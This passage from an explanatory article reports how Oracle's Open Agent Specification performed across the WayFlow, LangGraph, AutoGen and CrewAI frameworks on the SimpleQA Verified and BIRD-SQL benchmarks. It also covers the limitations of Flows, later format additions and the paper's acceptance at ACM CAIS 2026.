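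The gap widened on SimpleQA Verified when the team replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Llama 3.3 70B. AutoGen fell to 54.9%, while the other three scored between 77.6% and 82.3%. AutoGen supports only a model's built-in way of calling tools, which put it at a disadvantage with Llama. CrewAI had the best scores on SimpleQA Verified but was the slowest there with both models. On BIRD-SQL, it took about 12 seconds per question, roughly twice as long as LangGraph or AutoGen.

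The team also tested Flows, but only on WayFlow and LangGraph, because AutoGen and CrewAI cannot run a Flow that is not built around agents. This is a significant gap in a format meant to let developers define something once and run it anywhere. On SimpleQA Verified, the Flow first tried a quick search and had a language model judge the answer. If the answer was inadequate, the Flow split the question into smaller ones and searched again, repeating this until the answer passed or the Flow reached a limit. It scored 88.1% on WayFlow and 85.3% on LangGraph, and took an average of 23 seconds per question instead of about 5 or 6.

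For BIRD-SQL, the Flow planned a query, wrote it and then reviewed it. It scored 55.5% on WayFlow and 55.9% on LangGraph, at most 1.5 points above the single call. A 1.5-point difference is about 23 of the 1,534 questions, which could be due to chance.

An agent written by hand in each framework would have been a useful addition. Without one, it is hard to know whether a low score comes from the framework or from Oracle's adapter, and whether the translation loses anything. However, the team did not aim to beat existing agents, and its results show that a fairly complex description can run on software from several developers.

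Amini and colleagues say that a common format would make it easier to compare qualities such as safety across frameworks. They present Agent Spec as a tool for portability and evaluation, not as safety research, and none of the three benchmarks tested safety.

According to Oracle's *Introducing Open Agent Specification*, several of the company's products were adopting the format when it became open source. In 2026 Oracle added a standard way to define evaluations, so developers can test agents without tying the tests to one framework. The same release included a step that catches errors in part of a Flow and switches to another branch.

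ACM CAIS 2026, a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, accepted a version of the paper, *Open Agent Specification* (2026). This version has 20 authors, one more than the technical report, and is the latest publication that names Faucon.
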